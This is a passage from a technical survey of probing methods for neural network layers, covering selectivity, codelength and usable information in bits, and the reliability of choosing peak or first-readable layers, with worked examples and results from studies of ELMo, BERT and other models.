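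Here too, the result of a comparison can depend on the formula. For Llama, the real probe had an AUROC of 0.879 on multi-step arithmetic and 0.773 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The selectivities were 0.132 and 0.219, which puts GSM8K ahead. Dividing each selectivity by its maximum possible value, 1 minus the control probe's AUROC, gives 0.52 and 0.49, which puts multi-step arithmetic slightly ahead again. The control probe's AUROC on multi-step arithmetic was 0.747, so selectivity there could not have exceeded 0.253.

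*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) combines several baselines to test whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Braun trains a probe to separate suspect questions from reference questions that the model has presumably not seen. The two sets may also differ in topic, style or date, and the probe can use any of these differences. Braun therefore trains a nuisance baseline on four kinds of features: averaged token embeddings, short character sequences, counts such as length and punctuation, and the likelihood of each text under an unrelated language model. Excess separability is the probe's balanced accuracy minus the baseline's.

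In simulations without any memorisation, this score depended on the size of the baseline. A test on the largest excess across layers should have given false alarms 5% of the time, but the rate was 3% with 96 baseline features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. The simulated data had only 200 suspect items and 400 reference items, which made classifiers with more features harder to fit. The baseline's accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 as its size grew, so the probe's advantage appeared larger.

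Braun's solution is to compare layers instead. If the weights w_l of the layers add up to zero, a fixed baseline B cancels out:

Σ w_l (a_l − B) = Σ w_l a_l,

where a_l is the probe's balanced accuracy at layer l. The comparison might be the average of the deep layers minus the average of the shallow ones. This removes the effect of the baseline's size, but surface differences can themselves be easier to read at some layers than at others. In tests on Pythia models, a probe's accuracy at separating two groups of reference questions varied by up to 29.1 points across layers. Braun therefore estimates a baseline profile from such groups and subtracts it layer by layer.

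On real networks, however, this correction was very noisy. When Braun repeated it with different random splits of the reference questions, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the test statistic under permuted labels. One result had seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but including the baseline's uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. The method found no contamination even in models deliberately trained on the test questions, so the study does not establish whether such a signal exists in the activations.

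## Scoring probes in bits

Accuracy depends only on a probe's top answer. Two probes can label the same sentences correctly when one gives each right answer a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.99. One probe may also need 20,000 training examples to reach the accuracy that another reaches with 200. Both differences are evidence of how clearly a layer separates the classes, and scores in bits, unlike accuracy, can reflect both.

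### Entropy and cross-entropy

A probe assigns a probability to each possible label. If it assigns probability p to the correct label, its loss on that item is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 bits when p is 1, 1 bit at 1/2, 2 bits at 1/4 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The average loss over the test items is the probe's cross-entropy.

Entropy is the lowest average loss, in bits, that a predictor can reach without using the input. The predictor reaches it by giving each class a probability equal to its frequency. Entropy is 1 bit for two equally common classes, 3.46 bits for eleven, and 0.47 bits for the test set of 90 singular and 10 plural sentences. It is therefore the baseline for loss, as chance level is for accuracy.

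### Online codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the amount of training data by treating probing as a transmission problem. A sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. They agree in advance on the probe's design, its training procedure and the random seed. The sender transmits a first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes, because neither side has a trained probe yet. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels are left. Nobody has to transmit anything in practice, since the researcher only adds up the costs:

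L = t₁ log₂ K + C₂ + C₃ + … + C_S.

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, S is the number of blocks, and C_i is the total cost of block i for a probe trained on all the earlier blocks. L is the online codelength. An invented example has 800 labels from two classes:

| Block | Labels | Training labels | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
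| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | | | 400 |

Uniform coding, which uses log₂ K bits for every label, would need 800 bits. Compression is the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength, so here it is 2. Suppose the probe at another layer needs 1.0, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3 bits per label in the four blocks. It matches the first probe by the last block but learns more slowly, so its online codelength is 475 bits and its compression is 1.68.

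Uniform coding, like uniform guessing, ignores class imbalance. On labels with a 90/10 split, a probe that learns only the class frequencies needs about 0.47 bits per label, so its compression approaches 2.1 without using the activations.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The figures below are for the online code unless stated otherwise.

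### Real tags, control tags and untrained networks

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, with a random tag for each word type as the control task. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%), real / control | Codelength (kilobits), real / control | Compression, real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 29.5 / 16.9 |
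| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 53.1 / 9.9 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 44.3 / 7.1 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. But it needs much more data to learn the random tags, so their code is 1.7 times as long.

On the real tags, layers 1 and 2 differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, but the code is 20% longer at layer 2, so codelength favours layer 1. Selectivity favours layer 2. This disagreement comes from the control task, not the unit of measurement, because subtracting the real codelength from the control codelength also favours layer 2, by 602 kilobits to 419.

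For a second comparison, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. The table shows the results for layer 1 on seven tasks. The last two columns are calculated from their numbers and do not appear in their paper.

| Task | Accuracy (%), trained / untrained | Codelength (kilobits), trained / untrained | Fewer errors | Shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 192 / 294 | 49% | 35% |
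| Phrase type | 86.4 / 77.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 39% | 47% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 94.0 / 90.3 | 74 / 106 | 38% | 30% |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 35 | 23% | 23% |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 212 / 365 | 48% | 42% |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 51 / 65 | 24% | 22% |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 20% | 25% |

Voita and Titov argue that accuracy is not much higher for trained networks than for untrained ones, whereas codelength shows a large difference. On part-of-speech tagging, training raises accuracy by 2.1 points and shortens the code by a third, but those 2.1 points remove about half of the untrained network's errors. The percentage reduction in errors is at least as large as the percentage reduction in codelength on five of the seven tasks, so most of the contrast comes from comparing a difference in accuracy with a ratio of codelengths. This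 does not explain the control task result at the embedding layer, where accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones.

Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one in eight designs and lower in two. Codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. It also varied much less across designs for the real tags, from 163 to 173 kilobits, than for the control task's random tags, from 275 to 438 kilobits.

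Layer 1 beat layer 2 on the real tags in all ten designs, by both accuracy and codelength. However, changing the random seed could change which layer had higher accuracy. With one seed, layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another, layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38%. Codelength clearly separated the two layers over five seeds.

### Can a network add information?

Mutual information, which seems the natural measure of information in bits, is the entropy of the labels minus the entropy that remains for an ideal predictor that knows the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives the odd result that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does, if no two sentences produce identical activations. Let S be a sentence, T a label such as a part of speech, and R the activations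 that BERT computes from S. Processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce identical activations, an ideal predictor could reconstruct S from R, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two are equal.

The assumption is mild, because two long lists of real numbers are very unlikely to match exactly. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts only about language, not about the network. They also reject the preference for simple probes, because the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate of mutual information. They accept that a network may make information easier to extract, but leave others to define "easier".

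Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition by limiting the predictor. They first fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information, or V-information, that activations X give about a label Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach with the activations, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without them. The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so the true value cannot be negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

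Processing can increase usable information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message contains everything the plain text does, but a reader can use little of it until someone decrypts it. A layer can likewise make information usable to a linear probe. The argument of Pimentel and colleagues therefore rules out some claims, such as that a network creates syntactic information, but not claims about what a stated family of probes can extract.

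### The share of label entropy removed

Dividing usable information by the entropy of the labels gives a score with the same form as chance-normalised accuracy:

share removed = (H − CE)/H = 1 − CE/H,

where H is the label entropy and CE is the probe's cross-entropy on held-out items. It is 0 if the probe does no better than the class frequencies and 1 if it gives every correct label a probability of 1.

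Suppose a probe on a balanced two-class task has a cross-entropy of 0.40 bits, and one on a balanced eleven-class task has 1.73 bits. The first removes 0.60 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, or 60%. The second removes 1.73 of 3.46 bits, or 50%. The eleven-class probe provides nearly three times as much information, but the two-class probe recovers its property more completely.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Pimentel and colleagues estimated label entropy and cross-entropy for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. In English, the estimates were 3.61 and 0.23 bits for parts of speech, and 4.48 and 0.45 bits for grammatical dependencies. BERT therefore supplies more bits about dependencies (4.03 against 3.38) but removes a smaller share of their entropy (90% against 94%). *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes having bits as a common scale for many comparisons as a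 key strength of usable information, but tasks measured in bits can still have different maximums. *Bird's Eye* (2021) makes this point about sentence structures annotated under different linguistic theories, whose entropies can differ.

The share also captures partial information that accuracy misses. In the earlier task with labels for tense and number, the two probes have equal normalised accuracy. If their probabilities correctly reflect their uncertainty, the probe that always identifies the tense would have a share of 0.50, and the one that identifies the full label for a third of the examples and guesses the rest would have a share of 0.33.

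Like normalised accuracy, the share still depends on how the researcher groups the labels and on surface features of the input. Label errors lower the maximum share more than they lower the maximum normalised accuracy. When one in ten labels in a balanced two-class task is wrong at random, the maximum normalised accuracy is 0.80 but the maximum share is 0.53, because even an ideal probe has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits. Two tasks with the same number of classes can therefore have very different maximum shares if their label error rates differ.

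The amount of training data matters too. For parts of speech, BERT's share was 76% in Marathi, with 2,997 training words, and 94% in English, with 203,762. Part of that gap could come from the probe having fewer Marathi examples rather than from BERT.

### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, used online codelength to compare three twelve-layer language models. Earlier studies often trained one probe on a weighted sum of all layers and took a large learned weight as a sign that a layer held much of the relevant information. This is unreliable if the layers' activations differ in size, because a layer with small activations needs a larger weight to make the same contribution. XLNet's embeddings are much smaller than its other layers' activations. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest this is why an earlier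 study found that XLNet relied heavily on its embeddings for coreference.

They instead trained separate probes at every layer. For coreference, XLNet's embedding layer then had the lowest compression, 2.65, against 3.97 at layer 9. The table gives the layer with the highest compression for three of their five tasks, with the compression in brackets.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
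| Named entities | 9 (16.87) | 4 (15.46) | 6 (16.88) |
| Semantic roles | 7 (13.94) | 4 (13.32) | 7 (14.44) |
| Coreference | 9 (4.58) | 9 (3.97) | 10 (5.88) |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that, compared with BERT, linguistic information sits in earlier layers in XLNet and in later layers in ELECTRA. XLNet does peak earlier than BERT on two of these tasks. ELECTRA peaks later than BERT only on coreference, so the claim about ELECTRA depends mainly on their average over layers, weighted by compression.

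The conclusion about XLNet's embeddings changed, but Fayyaz and colleagues had both switched from mixing weights to separate probes and replaced accuracy with codelength, measured in bits. Separate probes alone remove the problem with activation size, and the study gives no accuracies by layer, so it does not show that codelength was needed.

In Voita and Titov's ELMo results, the best layer depended more on which code was used than on whether probes were scored in bits or by accuracy. The best layer was the same under accuracy and online codelength on all seven tasks. Under the variational code, it was different for named entities and for relations between nouns, although Voita and Titov describe the two codes as agreeing.

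### Calibration, block sizes and the choice of probe

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. A probe that is right on 90% of a balanced two-class task has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits if it always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. If it gives the same answers a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy rises to 0.998 bits, and the share of entropy removed falls from 0.53 to almost 0. Rescaling the probabilities on held-out data can correct this, so two researchers with the same activations can get different scores if only one of them rescales.

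Codelength also depends on how the researcher divides the data. Merging the first two blocks of the 800-label example into one block of 200 would raise the total from 400 to 420 bits, because the second hundred labels would also take 1 bit each. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount until they reach 100%. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) trains on the first 10% and then updates the probe after every ten items. These two schedules would give different codelengths for the same activations.

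Fayyaz and colleagues use compression to remove the effect of dataset size, and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. Compression removes only part of that effect. If the 800-label example had another 800 labels at 0.2 bits each, the total would be 560 bits against 1,600, and compression would rise from 2 to 2.86 with no change in the network.

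Dataset size can even reverse the ranking of two representations. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, construct a case in which the label depends on whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which a probe can use immediately but never perfectly. The other is the string, from which a suitable probe can learn the exact rule given enough examples. The noisy copy scores better on small datasets and the string on large ones, whether the measure is accuracy or codelength. Whitney and colleagues instead fix a target loss and count only the bits of loss above it as the probe learns.

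*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) recommends plotting information against the number of training examples. With few examples of English grammatical dependencies, probes on BERT and similar models did worse than the class frequencies alone, so the measured information was negative. Probes on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector, did not have this problem. As the number of examples grows, the curve approaches V-information for the chosen family of probes.

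Scores in bits still depend on the choice of probe family, as accuracy does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information in a highly nonlinear form but little that a restricted family can use. Belinkov notes that codelength also depends on the probe.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers suggest that scoring probes in bits is still uncommon, though there seems to be no systematic count. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes accuracy as the usual proxy for how accessible information is. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports test accuracy for tasks with two to eleven classes, and *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) compares accuracy with 1/K. *LUMOS* (2026) selects a layer by AUROC. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy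 Gradient* (2026) uses probes to predict numbers and reports R², the share of variance explained. Xu and colleagues show that R² is a rescaled form of usable information for linear probes with normally distributed errors, so some researchers measure usable information without calling it that.

Researchers who use codelength do not always define compression the same way. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online codelength by the uniform one, so lower values are better and the 800-label example would have a compression of 0.5.

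Some researchers convert a probe's accuracy into information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that picks the correct value from about 50 candidates with 73.9% accuracy when the language model itself answered wrongly. The paper converts this to about 2.32 nats, or 3.35 bits, using an expression that treats all wrong answers as equally likely. That is 59% of the 5.64 bits needed to identify one of 50 equally likely values, while the chance-normalised accuracy is 0.73. The paper calls the figure a proxy rather than a formal bound because looking only at the model's errors may change how often each value occurs. The conversion uses only the accuracy and the number of candidates, so it does not reflect how confident the probe was or how much data it needed.

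## Naming the layer where a task is read best

Researchers often reduce a layer profile to a single layer, usually the peak layer, which has the highest probe score. An alternative is the first readable layer, the shallowest layer whose score is within a stated tolerance of the maximum. The two can be far apart in a profile that rises quickly and then levels off.

The peak is unreliable when several layers have nearly equal accuracy. Suppose layers 8 to 20 of a network would all have an accuracy of about 0.90 on an unlimited supply of test items. On a real test set, chance makes each score slightly too high or too low, so any of these layers can score highest. A second test set could move the peak by ten layers even if no score changes by more than one percentage point.

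The layer chosen as best can vary widely with how the data is split. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a program will be correct before the language model has written it, and repeats the choice of layer on 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen on 16 splits, layer 29 on 13 and layer 33 on 8, while five other layers were chosen on the remaining 13. The AUROC hardly varied, at 0.881 ± 0.008.

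Near-ties between layers matter little if the layer is only used to get a score. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the top three candidate layers of each model differ by less than 0.015 in partial correlation, the paper's main measure, so picking another of the three would barely affect its comparisons. Near-ties matter much more if the layer number is the finding. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore gives a one-standard-deviation range of layers beside each peak. For one of its five probing tasks, the range covers nearly the whole network, and the paper makes no claim about depth from that peak.

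### Ties at the ceiling

In Jiang's experiments with nested brackets (Dyck-2), every architecture reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. The four-layer Mamba peaked at layer 2 with two training seeds and at layer 3 with the other two.

This caused trouble in a later measurement, in which Jiang deleted the probe's direction from the activations at the peak layer and recorded how much of its above-chance accuracy the network lost. The loss was 0.12 to 0.14 for the two seeds that peaked at layer 2 and 0.000 for the two that peaked at layer 3. If the layer 2 losses were 0.12 and 0.14, the four seeds have a mean of 0.065 and a standard deviation of 0.075. Because the measurements came from different layers, these figures would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that networks trained with different seeds depend on this direction to very different degrees.

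Jiang names the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum. This rule always gives a single answer, and it suits the question of where a property first becomes readable. However, a layer can fall just inside or outside the tolerance. The transformer's average normalised score of 0.993 at layer 0 of Dyck-2 equals an accuracy of 99.4%, about 0.6 points below the maximum, so the rule would give layer 1. Jiang's summary gives layer 0, perhaps because the probes in the deletion experiments scored 1.000 there. With a tolerance of one point, both sets of probes would give layer 0.

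The first readable layer can also vary because the networks themselves differ. Jiang writes that the rule changes nothing on Parity and S3, where the last layer is the only peak. But Parity could be read perfectly at layer 0 in one of the four GRUs, and Jiang's table gives the GRU's first readable layer as 0 to 3. Averaging these layers would give a value that matches none of the four networks.

Researchers also break exact ties in different ways. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) take the earliest of the tied layers. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, take the deepest, although they rank layers by the geometry of the activations, not by probe scores. In Mamba's average Dyck-2 profile, the earliest tied layer is layer 2 and the deepest is layer 3.

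### Ten tasks in BERT

One of the best-known claims about depth in language models depends on peak layers. In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) probed all twelve layers of BERT for ten properties of sentences. They concluded that BERT has surface features in its lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested this claim on the same scores in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*. They identified each task's peak layer, and also assigned every task a different layer so as to maximize the product of the accuracies.

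| Task | Type | Peak layer | Distinct layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 3 |
| Word content | Surface | 4 | 4 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | 6 | 6 |
| Top constituent | Syntactic | 7 | 8 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | Syntactic | 9 | 11 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 5 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 6 | 9 |
| Object number | Semantic | 7 | 7 |
| Odd word out | Semantic | 12 | 12 |
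| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 9 | 10 |

They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none, to compare these layers with the order surface, syntactic, semantic. For the peak layers, τ was 0.596 across all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. With distinct layers, it was 0.455 across all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks.

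Counting pairs reproduces the drop. Both surface tasks peak before all eight others, so all 16 of those pairs are in the expected order. Of the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks later in 8, earlier in 3 and at the same layer in 4. When no two tasks share a layer, it peaks later in 8 and earlier in 7, which is close to chance. The scores therefore support a difference between surface tasks and the rest, but give little support for any order between syntactic and semantic tasks.

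Tense shows why the second assignment could move tasks so far. It peaks at layer 9, but Niu and colleagues point out that layers 6 and 11 differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. A conclusion about whether BERT handles tense in its middle or top layers would therefore depend on three sentences in a thousand.

The result also depends on which tasks count as semantic. A reviewer objected that tense, subject number and object number are arguably matters of syntax or word form, and Niu and colleagues agreed. Counting these three tasks as syntactic raises τ for the peak layers, with surface tasks excluded, from 0.269 to 0.60 (a recalculation that is not in their paper). The low correlation is therefore partly a result of how the tasks are labeled, though the two remaining semantic tasks are too few to support the original claim.

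Niu and colleagues also trained a probe that learns, for each sentence, how much weight to give each layer. The correlations were again moderate when the surface tasks were included (0.503) and weak when they were not (0.134). The layer with the most weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.6 layers for tree depth and 2.4 for tense. For swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one random seed and 0.8 with another.

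### Thresholds as a share of the maximum

A tolerance can also be a share of the maximum. For example, a researcher can report the first layer to reach 90% of the peak score. Which layer that is depends on whether they normalise the scores first. On a balanced two-class task with a peak accuracy of 0.80, the threshold is a raw accuracy of 0.72. After chance normalisation, the peak is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.54, which is equivalent to a raw accuracy of 0.77.

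In general, let M be the highest accuracy, c the chance level and s the required share. The raw threshold is sM. The normalised threshold, converted back to accuracy, is

c + s(M − c) = sM + (1 − s)c.

The normalised rule is therefore stricter by (1 − s)c. With s = 0.9, this is 5 percentage points for two balanced classes and 0.9 for eleven. A raw share makes two-class properties seem readable at earlier layers. In an extreme case, a two-class task that peaks at 0.55 has a raw threshold of 0.495, so the property would count as readable at a layer where the probe performs at chance.

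The next table applies five rules to one invented two-class profile, with accuracies of 0.60, 0.68, 0.73, 0.775, 0.791, 0.797, 0.80 and 0.78 at layers 0 to 7.

| Rule | Accuracy required | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.80 | 6 |
| Within 0.5 points of the maximum | 0.795 | 5 |
| 90% of the gain above layer 0 | 0.78 | 4 |
| 90% of the normalised maximum | 0.77 | 3 |
| 90% of the raw maximum | 0.72 | 2 |

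The rule based on the gain above layer 0 gives the same layer with raw and normalised scores, because both ends of its scale come from the profile itself. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) uses it for a 48-block protein model, with probes that predict which parts of a protein belong to a binding pocket. Across twelve profiles, the layer by which 90% of the gain had accumulated ranged from 14 to 27. The paper says that most of the improvement is complete before the halfway point, although layer 27 is slightly past it. The rule works poorly when layer 0 already scores high, since 90% of a small gain can lie within the noise.

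A tolerance in percentage points names the same layer on either scale, provided the researcher rescales it along with the scores.

### Networks of different length

Layer 6 is halfway through a 12-layer network but only a quarter of the way through a 24-layer one. To compare networks of different depths, researchers usually divide the layer's number by the last layer's number, counting from 0. Jiang used this fractional depth for the task of counting open brackets in Python code. Pythia-160M, with 12 layers, came within one point of its best accuracy at layer 6, or 55% of its depth, and Mamba-130M, with 24 layers, did so at layer 19, or 83%.

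The percentages measure how early each network approaches its own best score, not how good that score is. Jiang considers them more informative than the accuracies, which were already high at the input layer. But because accuracy had so little room to rise, one point is a large part of the total gain, and a different tolerance could change both percentages.

Fractional depth is also coarse in networks with few layers. One layer is 9% of Pythia's depth and 4% of Mamba's. Counting layers from 1 and dividing by the total moves Pythia's layer from 55% to 58% but leaves Mamba's at 83%. Software can introduce a larger error. The Hugging Face library stores Mamba's activations after each block but those of Pythia's model family before each block, so the same index refers to different positions. Jiang aligned the two by locating the embedding layer in each, where a probe for bracket type should score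 at chance. The probe scored 0.496.

The difference between the two kinds of network does not seem to come from their number of layers alone. When Jiang probed larger versions without further training, using only two seeds, nesting depth was easiest to read at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia and layer 24 of 49 in Mamba. Even a correct percentage does not show that the networks do the same work at the same relative depth, because a network with twice as many layers need not spread each step over two of them.

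### Choosing a layer without the test data

Choosing the layer with the highest test score and reporting that same score biases comparisons between layers and tends to make the reported score too high. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, choose each layer on validation data and score it once on the test data. Choosing on the test data would have raised the score by 0.034 on average and reversed the comparison between the chosen layer and the output layer in 9 of 36 cases. The reversals favour the chosen layer because the highest test score cannot be below the output layer's. The effect was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), where the difference was between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task.

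The simplest remedy is a three-way split. *Legible Failures* (2026) divides 600 trials into thirds, trains the probes on the first, chooses the layer on the second and reports results from the last. This leaves only 200 trials for the final score. The chosen layer changed with the seed in 10 of 16 models.

Rotating which data is held out allows all of it to be used for both choosing a layer and scoring the probe. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a language model's activations at one of nine sentences and trained probes to identify the sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. They ran the experiment with three random seeds, which determined the passages and the disturbances. For each seed, they chose the layer where the probe had the highest mean accuracy on the other two seeds, then scored the probe at that layer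 on the held-out seed. The reported score is the mean of the three results.

On OLMo 3 32B before any training, all three rounds chose layer 60, out of layers numbered 0 to 63. The probes identified the sentence 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The rounds' agreement is reassuring, but any two of them share a seed in their selection data, and Rubin and colleagues warn against treating the three scores as independent experiments. All seeds also draw on the same 100 sentences, so the procedure does not test whether the same layer would be chosen for other text.

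For their main analysis, Rubin and colleagues instead read every training checkpoint at layer 24, so a rise in accuracy cannot come from switching layers. However, a fixed layer can underestimate a checkpoint that is easier to read at another layer, as the untrained network was. They also chose the fixed setting after seeing all the results.

A fixed fractional depth extends the idea to networks with different numbers of layers. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine language models and 24 text classification tasks in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. The figures below are changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with probing the last layer's output. The third column shows results from probing the normalised activations that enter the layer's feed-forward network.

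| Model | Layer output at 60% depth | Feed-forward input at 60% depth | Best location on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama3 1B | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama3 3B | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama3 8B | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma3 1B | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemma3 4B | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
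| Gemma3 12B | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Moving the probe to 60% depth while still using the layer's output gained only about 0.5 points on average and made one model's result worse. Using the feed-forward input at that depth gained 2.4 points and recovered 86% of the possible improvement. Most of the gain therefore came from changing which part of the layer was probed rather than the depth, so a layer number is incomplete unless the report also names the exact activations used.

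The 86% is hard to use as a forecast for new models because Odonnat and colleagues chose 60% depth after finding that the best depths of these same nine models lay between 50 and 70%, which favours the fixed rule. The best location is also chosen using the test scores, which makes the possible improvement look larger and the recovered share smaller. On individual tasks, the fixed location beat the last layer's output in 77.8% of 216 comparisons.

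A single layer is also unlikely to be best for every way of summarising a text's activations. Batra and colleagues compared layers across 25 models and 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs when they averaged the activations over all words, but late in the network in 66.8% of runs when they used the activations at a special summary token.

Their method instead picks a layer for each model and dataset from unlabelled activations, mostly by how evenly the activations spread over many directions and how stable that spread is. Across 383 cases, it picked the best layer 28.5% of the time and one of the best three 51.7% of the time, compared with 23.5% and 38.9% for always taking the last layer. On average, its choice scored only 1.8 points lower than the best layer.

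## Averaging over depth and measuring gains between layers

A peak layer does not show how a score built up. If two tasks both peak at layer 20, one may have gained almost everything by layer 2 while the other improved steadily. Researchers who want to use the scores from all layers can average over depth or measure how much each layer improves on an earlier one.

### Two averages for BERT

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) introduced the two best-known averages. Older language software often worked as a pipeline that labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

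They probed BERT-large, which has 24 layers above its embeddings, on eight tasks: parts of speech, phrase types, grammatical dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, semantic proto-roles (properties of a participant, such as whether it acted deliberately) and relations between nouns. The probe receives only the activations of one or two marked stretches of text, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence has to come from BERT. The score is micro-averaged F1.

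For the centre of gravity, the probe reads a mixture of all layers. If h_ℓ is a word's activation vector at layer ℓ, the probe's input is

γ · (s_0·h_0 + s_1·h_1 + … + s_L·h_L),

where L is the last layer, γ is a learned scale, and the weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns these weights during training. Tenney and colleagues take a large weight as evidence that a layer has more information about the task, and average the layer numbers accordingly:

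centre of gravity = Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, for ℓ from 0 to L.

The centre of gravity does not show how concentrated the weights are. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on layers 0 to 4 have a centre of gravity of 2, and so do five equal weights. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights depart from uniform.

The expected layer is based on test scores. Tenney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each depth ℓ, which reads a mixture of layers 0 to ℓ. If S_ℓ is its score, the gain from layer ℓ is Δ_ℓ = S_ℓ − S_(ℓ−1), and

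expected layer = (Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ) / (Σ Δ_ℓ), for ℓ from 1 to L.

This is roughly the layer at which the probe starts to label an item correctly, among items that need at least one layer above the embeddings. The description is approximate because F1, unlike accuracy, is not an average over items.

Tenney and colleagues report the same order for both averages: parts of speech, phrase types, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. They found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base. However, the two averages differ in depth. In BERT-large, the largest gains mostly fall in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that shallow cues are enough for many items, and only the hard ones need the later layers. They also found that individual sentences do not always follow this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes first label Toronto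 as a city, and change the label to an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as the one being beaten.

### What moves the expected layer

Suppose the cumulative probes for an invented task score 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.85 at layers 0 to 4.

| Layer | Score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | | |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
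| 4 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
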